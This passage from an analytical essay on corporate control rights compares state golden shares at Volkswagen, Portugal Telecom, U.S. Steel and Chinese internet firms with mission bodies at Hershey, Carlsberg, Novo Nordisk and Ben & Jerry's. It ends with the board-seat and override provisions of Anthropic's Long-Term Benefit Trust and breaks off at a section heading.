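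Britain kept its special shares in BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce after the ruling. The Court never ruled on those two shares, and the treaty lets a member state take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in arms production. The rule on capital also mainly limits governments. Writing the BAA share into a company's articles did not exempt Britain from the rule, but a share that private owners create for a private trust, like the one at Reuters, is not ordinarily a state measure.

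### Seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board

The Court's leading case on board seats concerned Volkswagen. In the 1950s the federal government, the state of Lower Saxony, the company's workers and their trade unions all claimed to own the carmaker. In a 1959 compromise, the workers and unions gave up their claim in return for protection against any single dominant shareholder. A 1960 law turned Volkswagen into a stock company, in which the federal government and Lower Saxony each kept 20%.

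The Commission challenged three provisions of that law:

- The federal government and Lower Saxony could each appoint two members of the supervisory board for as long as they held any shares.
- No shareholder could cast more than 20% of the votes, however many shares it held.
- Major resolutions needed more than 80% of the capital represented at the meeting, compared with 75% under general company law. A holder of 20% could therefore block them.

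Germany replied that the law merely recorded a private agreement among people with claims to the company. In *Kommission der Europäischen Gemeinschaften gegen Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2007), the European Court of Justice held that the agreement was still a state measure, because once parliament had put it into a law, the original parties could no longer change it by themselves.

Under general German company law, a company's articles may let particular shareholders, or the holders of particular shares, appoint up to a third of the shareholders' representatives on the supervisory board. Shareholders have ten of the twenty seats on Volkswagen's board, so the two governments could together have appointed three representatives under that rule, but the special law gave them four, two each. The European Court of Justice's *The Volkswagen Law Restricts the Free Movement of Capital* (2007) also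 objected that this right did not depend on the size of their holdings. Each government could have sold almost all its shares and kept both seats, which would have given it more influence, and other shareholders less, than their investments warranted.

Germany said the provisions protected workers, minority shareholders and jobs. The Court did not reject those aims, but held that Germany had not explained why governments needed a permanent position in the company to achieve them. The ruling left open whether a state with a better explanation could keep a right to appoint voting directors.

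Germany repealed the right to appoint board members and the 20% voting cap, but kept the 20% blocking minority. In June 2008 the Commission began a new procedure against Germany over the blocking minority and, according to EUbusiness, over Volkswagen's articles, which repeated all three provisions of the old law. It later asked the Court to fine Germany €282,725.10 for each day of further delay and €31,114.72 for each day of past delay, according to the European Court of Justice's *La Cour de justice rejette le recours formé par la Commission* (2013).

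In October 2013 the Court ruled for Germany. It held that its 2007 judgment had condemned the blocking minority only in combination with the voting cap, which Germany had since repealed. *European Court of Justice Rejects European Commission Action against Germany* (2013), a post on Jim Hamilton's blog, explains that the Court refused to consider the complaint about Volkswagen's articles because the 2007 judgment had dealt only with the law. The Court therefore did not decide whether the articles were compatible with the treaty.

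Lower Saxony also got its seats back in December 2009, when Volkswagen's shareholders changed the articles to let it appoint two members of the supervisory board while it holds at least 15% of the ordinary shares. The new right stays within the general limit of a third and requires a substantial investment. The federal government had already sold its shares in the 1980s. Lower Saxony lost very little in practice, since it still has two seats and can still block major resolutions with 20% of the votes.

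Lower Saxony's two seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board are valuable because the ten employee representatives often share the state's interest in protecting jobs. Together they have 12 of the 20 votes. The Volkswagen law also requires a two-thirds majority of the supervisory board to build or move a factory, which the Commission did not challenge in these cases.

### Portugal's control over who became a director

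Electing a third of Portugal Telecom's board and its chair needed Portugal's consent, though the state did not appoint directors itself, according to Agence Europe's *Exercising special rights attributed to Portuguese state* (2010). The state had put these rights into the company's articles in 1995, when it held 54.2% of the capital. It later sold everything except 500 golden shares out of about a billion shares. It also kept vetoes over changes to the articles, capital increases and other major decisions.

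At the end of June 2010 the Portuguese state used its 500 golden shares to stop Portugal Telecom from selling its stake in Vivo, Brazil's largest mobile phone company, to the Spanish company Telefónica for €7.15 billion. Shareholders had voted overwhelmingly for the sale, according to City AM's *PT's golden shares ruled illegal by EU*.

The Court ruled against Portugal on 8 July. Portugal had argued that it needed the shares to keep the telephone network running in a crisis, war or terrorist attack. The European Court of Justice's *Das Halten von „golden shares" an Portugal Telecom* (2010) accepts that this could be a valid aim, but finds that Portugal had not explained how the shares would help. Neither the law nor the articles set any conditions for using them. The state defended its rights as protection for Portugal's own network, but used them in the Vivo veto to stop the sale of a Brazilian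 business.

Connectivity Business News reported that the judgment did not specify whether it applied to past uses of the shares, including the Vivo veto. The Portuguese government said it respected the ruling but would look for ways to protect national interests. Before the end of July, Telefónica raised its offer to €7.5 billion and Portugal Telecom accepted. Portugal Telecom also agreed to buy about 22% of another Brazilian company, Oi, which let it stay in Brazil, and this time the government did not object. The veto delayed the sale by about four weeks and may have helped to obtain another €350 million, although Telefónica had already raised its offer before the veto and might have paid more anyway.

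Portugal abolished the golden shares in July 2011, as it had promised the European Union and the International Monetary Fund in return for emergency loans. Portugal Telecom later merged with Oi, which sold the Portuguese business to the foreign-owned group Altice in 2015. The state could no longer use a golden share to oppose that sale.

Two similar cases concerned other ways of controlling a board. The Portuguese state held 25.73% of the capital of the electricity company Energias de Portugal and could object to directors whom shareholders had elected. According to EUbusiness, it could then appoint a replacement for whoever had received the fewest votes or was last on the list. The only condition was that the appointment safeguard the public interest, which the European Court of Justice found too general (quoted in Dudkowiak, 2010). The Court later ruled against Portugal's rights at the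 oil company Galp, including a veto over the appointment of up to a third of the directors.

European governments have since relied more on laws that apply to whole industries. Italy replaced its golden shares in 2012 with statutory powers over companies in defence and other strategic sectors, and in 2019 the European Union adopted a common framework for screening foreign investment. These powers let a government block a harmful purchase without holding shares, but they do not give it a seat on the board.

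### The American share in U.S. Steel

The United States government acquired its golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025 as a condition of allowing the Japanese company Nippon Steel to buy the steelmaker for about $15 billion. The government had not owned U.S. Steel, so the share was not a right kept after privatisation. President Biden had blocked the purchase that January on national security grounds, and the United Steelworkers union also opposed it. Spotlight PA (2025) reported that the risk of a permanent block led Nippon Steel to offer the golden share and promise more investment, about $11 billion in total.

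The government's rights are in both a national security agreement and U.S. Steel's charter. The charter creates one share of Class G preferred stock with no ordinary claim on profits. Its holder can appoint one director, and the company needs written consent for a list of decisions. Newsio (2025) and AIST's *Trump Appoints Two Commerce Officials to Oversee U. S. Steel Golden Share* (2025) together mention these:

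- changing the company's name or moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh
- relocating the company outside the United States
- closing production facilities, with specific protection for Granite City Works in Illinois through 2027
- cutting employees' base salaries through 2030
- reducing, waiving or delaying $10.8 billion of promised investment
- buying an American business that competes with U.S. Steel or its suppliers

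The charter also gives President Trump powers by name. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'* explains that while Trump is president, consent must come from him or someone he designates. At other times, it must come from the Treasury and Commerce departments, according to S&P Global. A later president would control those departments but would not automatically inherit Trump's personal role. The union's president, David McCall, said that Trump had "assumed a startling degree of personal power over a corporation."

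Nippon Steel owns all the ordinary stock, so it elects the rest of the board. The national security agreement requires a majority of directors to be American citizens, but it does not let the government choose most of the board. AIST's *U. S. Steel Announces its Board of Directors* (2025) lists seven directors, four of them Americans, including three new independent directors. The chairman, however, was Takahiro Mori, a vice chairman of Nippon Steel. In Nippon Steel's *U. S. Steel Announces Board of Directors* (2025), the companies presented the American majority as compliance with the agreement.

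The government first put pressure on U.S. Steel in September 2025, after the company told workers at Granite City that it would stop sending steel slabs there for processing but keep paying the roughly 800 employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly told the chief executive, David Burritt, that Trump would use the golden share to prevent this, and the company reversed its decision. It was arguable whether a plant with no work but a full payroll had closed, so the threat may have achieved more than the written right guaranteed. The government also sets the tariffs that protect American steelmakers, which gave the company another reason to avoid a dispute.

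Trump used the appointment right two months later. In a letter to the company, he wrote that the government "must closely monitor U.S. Steel" and its compliance with the agreement. He named William Kimmitt, a senior Commerce Department official, to exercise the consent rights, and appointed a "Class G Director". According to AIST, this was David Shapiro, the chief counsel of a Commerce Department office that promotes investment. The companies had described the seat as one for an independent director, but Shapiro, although independent of Nippon Steel, works for the government.

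In 2026 the share became an issue in negotiations over the steelworkers' pay. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *How has U.S. Steel changed since Nippon took over a year ago?* (2026) reported that the union official Bernie Hall would negotiate with Nippon Steel from 20 July. By September, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026), the security agreement was complicating labour relations at both U.S. Steel and its competitor Cleveland-Cliffs. Noah (2026), in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections*, argued that the share put Trump in a difficult position.

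The consent rights listed above do not let the president settle a strike or order a pay rise, but they do let the president stop the company from cutting salaries or closing plants. That makes it hard to regard the president as an outsider when workers and managers disagree. British ministers had avoided some of this entanglement by limiting their special shares to matters such as ownership, nationality and the sale of assets. The published accounts describe a threat over Granite City, an appointment and a background role in the pay talks, but no formal refusal of consent.

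### One per cent in China

China calls its version "special management shares". In 2013 the Communist Party's leadership proposed trying them in state-owned media companies that had become commercial businesses. In 2017 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued rules that provided for such shares in qualifying online news providers. A state body usually buys about 1% of a subsidiary and gets the right to appoint a director.

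In an early example from 2020, a state-backed company paid about 10.7 million yuan ($1.5 million) for 1% of a subsidiary of Weibo, which runs a large social media service. The stake let the buyer appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto certain decisions about content and future financing. This arrangement combined appointment and veto rights, as at U.S. Steel.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sold 1% of its main Chinese subsidiary to a state-backed company in April 2021. The buyer's owners included a fund connected to the internet regulator and a body linked to the state broadcaster. The buyer appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors, Wu Shugang, an official who had worked in propaganda and internet regulation. The subsidiary, now called Beijing Douyin Information Service, holds licences for the video app Douyin and the news app Toutiao. Wu reportedly controlled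 its content and had a say in its business strategy and senior appointments.

Foreign investors mostly hold their shares in ByteDance's parent company in the Cayman Islands. The state's board seat is at the subsidiary that needs the Chinese licences, so it gives the state no direct vote at the parent. TikTok says the stake was meant to obtain a news licence in China and has no bearing on TikTok's operations elsewhere. Critics doubt that the state's influence is limited to its formal rights at the subsidiary, because the people who run the subsidiary also matter to the rest of the group.

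It is also hard to tell how much the seat adds to the state's influence inside China. In April 2018, three years before the state had a stake, regulators ordered ByteDance to close its joke-sharing app Neihan Duanzi, and the company complied. The state could therefore close an app without a director's vote, but a director can learn about plans before the public does and object to them privately. Such objections would rarely become public, so the lack of reported vetoes does not show that the directors have been passive.

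The model has spread to other companies. In January 2023 a fund linked to the regulator took 1% of a subsidiary of the online retailer Alibaba and appointed a director there. The state kept its power to fine and restrict internet companies, so such stakes added to its existing controls. Some investors still took the Alibaba stake as a sign that the government's two-year campaign of fines and restrictions was ending, and saw small stakes as a milder form of control than that unpredictable campaign.

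### Seats compared with vetoes

Governments mostly wanted vetoes so they could stop visible changes. Belgium wanted to keep its pipelines available, Britain to keep BAA's airports in suitable hands, and the United States to keep U.S. Steel's factories open and its headquarters in Pittsburgh. A charter can list such changes, and a company would find it hard to hide the closure of a steelworks. Portugal's vetoes were broader, and it used its veto over Vivo partly to bargain.

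Governments used board seats for purposes that are harder to list. Belgium's representatives could hear about a board decision in time for the minister to annul it, so their lack of a vote mattered little. The American government wanted someone inside the company to monitor compliance. China's government wanted continuous influence over content, which changes too quickly for a veto over named transactions to be much use. Lower Saxony wanted votes because, with the employees' support, its two seats could decide whether Volkswagen cut jobs.

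The European test is easier to meet with a veto than with a voting director. A government can limit a veto to particular assets, set a deadline and give reasons that a court can review, whereas a director votes on whatever comes before the board and normally gives no official reasons. Belgium avoided this difficulty by taking away its representatives' votes, and Lower Saxony avoided it by obtaining its seats from the other shareholders under company law.

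A director's legal duties can also conflict with what the government wants. Shapiro, like any director of a Delaware company, owes duties to U.S. Steel and its stockholders, and Nippon Steel owns all the stock except the golden share. If the company wanted to close a money-losing plant, he might have to weigh the losses as a director even though his government employer wanted the plant open. Kimmitt can put the government's interests first when he refuses consent, because he is not acting as a director.

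## Hershey, Carlsberg, Novo Nordisk and Ben & Jerry's: control used and lost, 2000 to 2026

Disputes since 2000 have tested the power of four mission-driven private bodies over company boards. A charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and foundations control Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, in each case mainly through shares with extra votes. The independent board of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's owned no shares and relied instead on terms that Unilever accepted when it bought the company in 2000. By January 2026, all of the board's independent directors had gone.

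### Hershey's trustees try to sell

Milton Hershey and his wife, Catherine, created a trust in 1909 to support a school for orphans in Pennsylvania, and he later gave it his shares in the chocolate company. In 2002 the trust held about 31% of the stock and 77% of the votes, because most of its shares carried ten votes each. Other shareholders elected a sixth of the directors as a separate class, and the trust could choose the rest. The company also needed the trust's approval to issue any shares that would end the trust's voting control.

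These rights protected the trust against investors, but they did not stop the trust from selling. More than half of its assets were in Hershey stock, so a long slump in the chocolate business could have hurt the school. In July 2002 news broke that the trustees wanted to sell the company. Employees, former pupils and townspeople protested, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, went to court. Fisher was running for governor, and his staff had reportedly encouraged the trustees to diversify.

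American attorneys general can sue to enforce charitable trusts on the public's behalf, a power that later mattered at OpenAI too. On 4 September a county judge, Warren Morgan, temporarily barred the trustees from committing to a sale of Hershey. The chewing gum maker Wrigley had offered about $12.5 billion, but on 17 September the trustees voted ten to seven to call off the sale. Pennsylvania then changed its law, which now requires trustees in this position to consider the effect on the local community and to notify the attorney general before giving up control.

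The trustees had been willing to sell a company that Milton Hershey had tied closely to his school and his town. They may not have been abandoning their purpose, because the trust existed to support the school and its deed did not require it to keep the company. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in 2008 that cancelling the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, of which roughly $850 million would have gone to the trust. If they are right, Fisher protected the town at the expense of the children the trust was supposed to help.

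Their estimate measures how the stock market reacted at the time. In 2016 the food company Mondelez offered $107 a share for Hershey, about 2.4 times what Wrigley had offered, after adjusting for a stock split. Hershey rejected that bid as well. The increase between the two offers is roughly 6% a year before dividends, so keeping the shares was not a disaster, though a diversified portfolio might have done as well with less risk.

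The effect of Fisher's lawsuit is also hard to judge, because the trustees were divided and under heavy public pressure, and they gave up the sale before a full trial. But seven of them still wanted to sell with the injunction in force, which suggests that the sale could easily have gone ahead without the lawsuit.

By 2007 Hershey was losing market share and its profits were falling. In October the trust said publicly that it was dissatisfied with the results, and in November it used its votes to replace most of the directors. Kenneth Wolfe, a former chief executive, became chairman. The trust said it would keep control of the company.

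Here a mission body acted much as any demanding majority shareholder would. But the school depends partly on Hershey's dividends, so higher profits also served the trust's charitable purpose. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) put Hershey and Novo Nordisk among companies whose controlling bodies have missions closely aligned with investors' interests. The events of 2002 fit that description badly, since investors welcomed the proposed sale and the state stopped it.

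### Carlsberg's foundation loosens its own rule

Until 2007, the Carlsberg Foundation's statutes required it to own at least 51% of Carlsberg's share capital, so the brewer could issue new shares only if the foundation bought about half of them. This restricted Carlsberg's growth, because large brewers were merging and it needed capital to take part. In 2007 the foundation revised the statutes to require at least 25% of the capital and 51% of the votes.

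The change allowed Carlsberg to issue many more new shares. If a holder had 51 of a company's 100 shares, the company could now issue another 104 to other investors before that holding fell to 25%. Because a quarter of the capital can carry 77% of the votes when it consists of ten-vote shares, the foundation would in practice fall to the minimum share of capital long before it fell to the minimum share of votes.

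In 2008 Carlsberg joined Heineken in buying the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle for £7.8 billion, and it raised about 30 billion kroner by issuing shares. The Carlsberg Foundation's share of the capital fell from just over half to about 30%, but the foundation kept more than 70% of the votes.

The Carlsberg Foundation itself wanted to change the rule that was meant to restrain it, though Danish law generally requires a public authority to approve such amendments. The change hardly amounted to abandoning the foundation's purpose. The foundation gave up some of its capital but none of its control, whereas the trustees of Reuters gave up their ban on control by a single owner a year later.

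The purchase had mixed results. It gave Carlsberg sole control of Baltika, the leading Russian brewer. The Russian state seized Baltika in 2023, and Carlsberg sold it at a heavy loss the following year. The old rule might have prevented that loss, but only by preventing most other large acquisitions too.

### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces the board

By October 2025, shares in Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes drug Ozempic and the obesity drug Wegovy, had lost more than half their value since mid-2024. Its American rival Eli Lilly had overtaken it in the obesity market. In May the company had announced the departure of its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, had begun attending board meetings as an observer. Sørensen had run the company until 2016.

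The foundation and the company's board then disagreed about how many directors to replace, and how quickly. The board, led by Helge Lund, proposed to add some new expertise while keeping most of its members, but the foundation wanted a much broader change. Sørensen said that the board had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market. On 21 October the company announced that Lund and the six other independent directors would step down, and the foundation proposed Sørensen as chair.

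Some institutional investors, including Norway's sovereign wealth fund, objected that one person would chair both the company and its controlling owner, and worried that the new board would not be independent enough to protect other shareholders. But the foundation held about 77% of the votes, enough to decide the result alone, and shareholders elected its candidates at an extraordinary meeting on 14 November.

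As at Hershey in 2007, the foundation was pursuing better commercial results. Its articles tell it to provide a stable basis for the company's business, so it can fairly argue that rescuing the business is part of its mission. But losing seven experienced directors at once is an odd way to provide stability, and the old board had already changed the chief executive and announced about 9,000 job cuts. Sørensen's double role also reduces the distance between foundation and company that Hansmann and Thomsen's project associated with better performance.

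It is too early to judge Novo Nordisk's new board by its results. In February 2026 the company forecast that sales would fall that year, but lower American prices and expiring patents would have hurt sales under any board.

### Ben & Jerry's: directors with no shareholder behind them

Unilever paid $43.60 a share for Ben & Jerry's, in a deal that Unilever (2000) valued at $326 million. To buy a company known for its progressive campaigns, it agreed to share power with an independent board. Unilever owned all the stock, appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for protecting the brand, and could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways the board reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand's integrity.

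Fried and Reiter explain that nine of the 11 seats on Ben & Jerry's board belonged to "Class I" directors, who chose their own colleagues and successors. The name refers to a class of directors, not of stock. The Class I directors' rights were in the company's articles as well as the merger agreement and a shareholders' agreement, so they did not rest on contract alone. But no outside body held a special share, so if the directors lost their seats, no separate shareholder could elect replacements or veto a change in the rules.

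Under the merger agreement, Unilever could remove one of the directors only if a majority of the class asked for it in writing, according to *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief that Ben & Jerry's Foundation filed jointly with the directors. The brief quotes Ronald Soiefer, a former Unilever lawyer, who was confident that the arrangement would last: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." When the deal was announced, Food Online (2000) reported that two board members could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement.

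For two decades, Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever kept most of their disputes private. The board says its objections persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont.

Ben & Jerry's broke openly with Unilever in July 2021, when it announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract at the end of 2022. Unilever had objected to the announcement, which led several American states to sell Unilever securities. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the rights it needed to keep selling in Israel and the territories indefinitely. The Ben & Jerry's board sued that July. A judge declined to suspend the transfer, and the two sides settled in December. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to make payments to human rights groups and Palestinian almond farmers.

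Fried and Reiter argue that the board was a failure because its announcement harmed Unilever's investors and ended in permanent sales in the territories, the opposite of what the directors wanted. They also argue that taking a position on Israel fell outside the company's historical mission, which the articles call "nonpartisan". The paper discloses that Fried was an expert witness in a related confidential arbitration.

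Parts of this argument are weaker than others. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, but the board cannot have caused all of the loss, because Unilever also made a badly received attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business in January 2022. On the mission, the directors point out in their brief that Ben & Jerry's had campaigned on Cold War spending and the Gulf War before Unilever bought it. The sales continued because Unilever overrode the board, so the case is at least as good an example of a mission body with too little power as of one with too much.

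### How the independent directors lost their seats

The directors sued again in November 2024, less than two years after the settlement, alleging that Unilever had blocked statements calling for a ceasefire in Gaza. They later added claims that it had blocked criticism of President Trump and ousted the chief executive, David Stever, for cooperating with the directors. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's and said that Stever had resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

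On 6 December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as a listed company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Unilever kept a 19.9% stake, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026). According to the directors' brief, Magnum had told investors that the governance of Ben & Jerry's "will not change" as a result of the separation.

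Within ten days Magnum had adopted new eligibility rules for directors. One was a nine-year limit that counted past service, which disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and directors Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson. Another required directors to certify a new code of conduct. CFO Brew's *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben & Jerry's board* (2026) reported that the last independent directors did not certify it and left on 1 January. That left two of the eight directors, whom Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) described as linked to Magnum and Unilever. Magnum also refused to seat Chris Miller, a former head of Ben & Jerry's social mission, whom the Class I directors had nominated.

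The directors argue that disqualifying them amounted to removing them, and that nobody had made the written request that removal required. Judging by their brief, Magnum and Unilever replied that they had amended the bylaws lawfully and that the directors had waived their objection. The merger agreement, which *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (Cohen, 2022) put before the court in the first lawsuit, allows the bylaws to be changed as the bylaws or the law provide. But that does not mean a new bylaw can cancel a separate promise about removal, since the promise would then have had very little value from the start.

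On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the merger agreement listed all the Class I directors' powers and that suing on the company's behalf was not among them, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). The foundation had no such right either. Castel acknowledged that these limits were "in tension" with the authority the same agreement gave the board. The right that Food Online reported in 2000 had belonged to only two board members. The former directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over missed payments. Magnum replaces Unilever as the main defendant.

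Ben & Jerry's board had a promise that looked permanent, but it could enforce it only by suing a much richer company. It then learned that it was the wrong party to bring most claims. Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026) reports that corporate lawyers now ask whether the structure was ever designed to last.

The contract may not be to blame. The arrangement worked for about twenty years without a lawsuit, and the first lawsuit ended in a settlement with new promises. Shareholders may also have to go to court to enforce rights in a charter, as the preferred shareholders of Avatex did. A special share might not have stopped the new rules either, since even in Delaware a company's bylaws may set qualifications for its directors.

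But a trust holding a share with the right to elect nine directors would have been better placed. It would have remained a shareholder after its directors lost their seats, so it could have elected others who met the new rules. The Class I directors could choose successors only while some of them were still in office. The trust could also have sued as a shareholder, without having to show that a merger agreement allowed it to.

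Magnum's side has since begun to fill the empty board seats. On 26 August Ben & Jerry's said it had selected three new independent directors. It also signalled that it would replace the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had received more than $68 million from Unilever over 24 years. Co-founder Ben Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*) that the company had added the directors improperly. A spokesperson replied that the appointments gave Ben & Jerry's the governance required by the merger agreement.

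Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation, saying they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. Magnum alleges that she was abusive and discriminatory as chair, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

The foundation has lost its funding and had to leave its office in July. It will suspend operations on 31 December 2026 unless a court rules in its favour, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026). It expects its legal challenge to continue into 2027, so it may have to do so before a court decides whether Magnum owed it the money.

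## Anthropic gives a trust a growing number of board seats, 2023 to mid-2026

The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had no shareholder to elect replacements when they lost their seats. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, created such a shareholder in 2023 by issuing a new class of shares, Class T stock, to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust could elect one director at first, then two, and eventually a majority. The directors it elected became a majority in April 2026, but one resigned 38 days later, leaving the board evenly split.

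### Why Anthropic added a trust

The documents for Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, the company and its advisers redesigned the committee as a trust. They created the Class T stock in May 2023, at the close of the company's $450 million Series C funding round.

Anthropic explained its reasons that September. It was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors could lawfully weigh the public's interests against those of investors. But only stockholders could elect, remove or sue the directors, and companies often pay directors in stock, so the directors had little incentive to consider the public.

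Anthropic thought this mattered more for AI than for most products because of externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction for people who never agreed to it. Unlike customers and suppliers, the general public cannot bargain for better terms. Anthropic expected AI's externalities to be unusually large, ranging from national security risks to economic disruption, and believed that the law had not yet adapted to them. It therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", to which a majority of directors would eventually be accountable.

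Anthropic meant the trust for rare, high-stakes questions and did not expect it to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. For example, the trust could make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if a rival might then release a model first.

Delaware law supports Anthropic's diagnosis because a public benefit corporation's intended beneficiaries cannot sue. But the trust works as a remedy only if its trustees are willing to use their power, which raises the question of who can hold them to account.

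### A trust with a purpose and no beneficiaries

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, so unlike an ordinary trust, it has no beneficiaries who can take the trustees to court. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its purpose mirrors the company's. Under its terms, the trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of people its conduct affects. They are not supposed to pursue safety without regard to the other aims.

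The trust agreement allows Anthropic and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough to enforce the trust, but it does not give the public that power. Hershey's trust is a charity, but Anthropic's lawyers set up this one under a Delaware statute for non-charitable purpose trusts, so an attorney general would not ordinarily have the power to sue the trustees.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the Class T stock carries only a very small claim on the company's money. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, who serve one-year terms, and sitting trustees choose new ones after consulting the company. A trust institution in Delaware acts as an administrative trustee, with narrow duties that keep the trust under Delaware law.

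A separate agreement lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit.

### Seats that arrive with time or money

The trust was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority within four years whatever happened, but that fundraising could bring this forward. The exact terms of the last step became public in June 2024, when Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the blog AI Lab Watch, obtained the charter from the state of Delaware. As quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), the trust would gain its third seat on the earlier of two dates:

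- 24 May 2027
- eight months after Anthropic's board determined that the company had raised $6 billion in total

Anthropic met the funding condition first, so the trust gained the right to a second seat in July 2024 and a third in November 2024, about two and a half years before the final deadline. The right to the third seat took effect eight months after the board's determination, so the board must have made that determination around March 2024, when Amazon invested another $2.75 billion.

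Anthropic's fundraising diluted other stockholders but gave the trust more board seats, whereas raising capital usually weakens a body meant to protect a company's mission. When the board later grew to seven, the trust's allotment rose to four, so it kept its right to appoint a majority.

Anthropic said it started slowly so that it would have time to correct mistakes in an untested structure. It also thought that a young company works best with few people to satisfy, and that its effects on the public grow as it matures. The same deal created a board seat for a director elected by the Series C and later investors.

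### Advance notice

The Class T stock also entitles the trust to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. From July 2024, Anthropic had to give five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of the votes. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2%, though he said he did not know what downsides that would have for the company. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous reading of the charter, Anthropic must also notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable AI model.

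A right to notice is weaker than a right to block. Anthropic's trustees would have five days to persuade their directors to stop the transaction, or to replace those directors. That is a short time, since most of the trustees have demanding jobs elsewhere.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes a stronger trust that can block important decisions. Earlier accounts by Anthropic and its lawyers mention only a right to notice, so before the flotation the trust could probably block decisions only through the directors it appointed.

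### The override

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to change it. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes, but it also disclosed "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained seats.

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change, or a supermajority of stockholders can make it alone. Until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, the trustees and the directors could also agree on a change without the stockholders. They do not explain this limit, but it probably exists because the trustees could otherwise have elected directors who would approve the changes they wanted.

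Neither account gave the size of the supermajority. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (May 2024), Stein-Perlman argued that this omission made the trust impossible to assess, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. He added that stockholders might never need to use the override, because trustees who knew about it might avoid provoking them. He also argued that Anthropic could easily publish a few percentages, so its failure to do so suggested that the terms would look bad.

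The history of golden shares supports the point about unused threats. The argument from silence is weaker, because private companies routinely keep agreements with investors confidential. Stein-Perlman wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, promise to announce any changes to it, and say which directors the trust had elected. He did not claim that the trust should have as much power as possible.

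### Where 75% and 85% come from

The figures people usually quote for the override, 75% and later 85%, come from the charter that Stein-Perlman obtained the following month. It defines a "Transfer Approval Threshold" that stockholders must reach before Anthropic can amend the charter's provisions on the trust. They could reach it in either of two ways, and the requirements for both rose a year after the trust gained its third seat.

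| | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes by three groups | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A stock and of the other voting preferred stock | At least 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
| One combined vote, excluding Class T | At least 75% of the votes | At least 85% of the votes |

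Quoting only the 75% or 85% threshold can therefore make a change sound harder than it was. Until November 2025, a simple majority of each of three classes would have been enough: the founders' stock, the Series A stock from the first large funding round, and the later voting preferred stock. The founders could stop a change from passing this way if they voted together. In the combined vote, they and any allies needed more than a quarter of the votes to block a change, or more than 15% from November 2025.

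Who holds the voting stock matters as much as the percentage. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, said in 2024 that Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so neither would count towards a supermajority. Nor would the Series B stock, much of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had originally bought. Excluding these shares kept Anthropic's two largest commercial partners out of the decision but left the power with fewer holders, and outsiders could not tell how many votes each had.

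Amending the charter's provisions on the trust also required approval from at least 75% of the board, which means four directors on a board of five. Once the trust had elected three of the five, at least two of those three would have had to agree.

### Replies to the "powerless" argument

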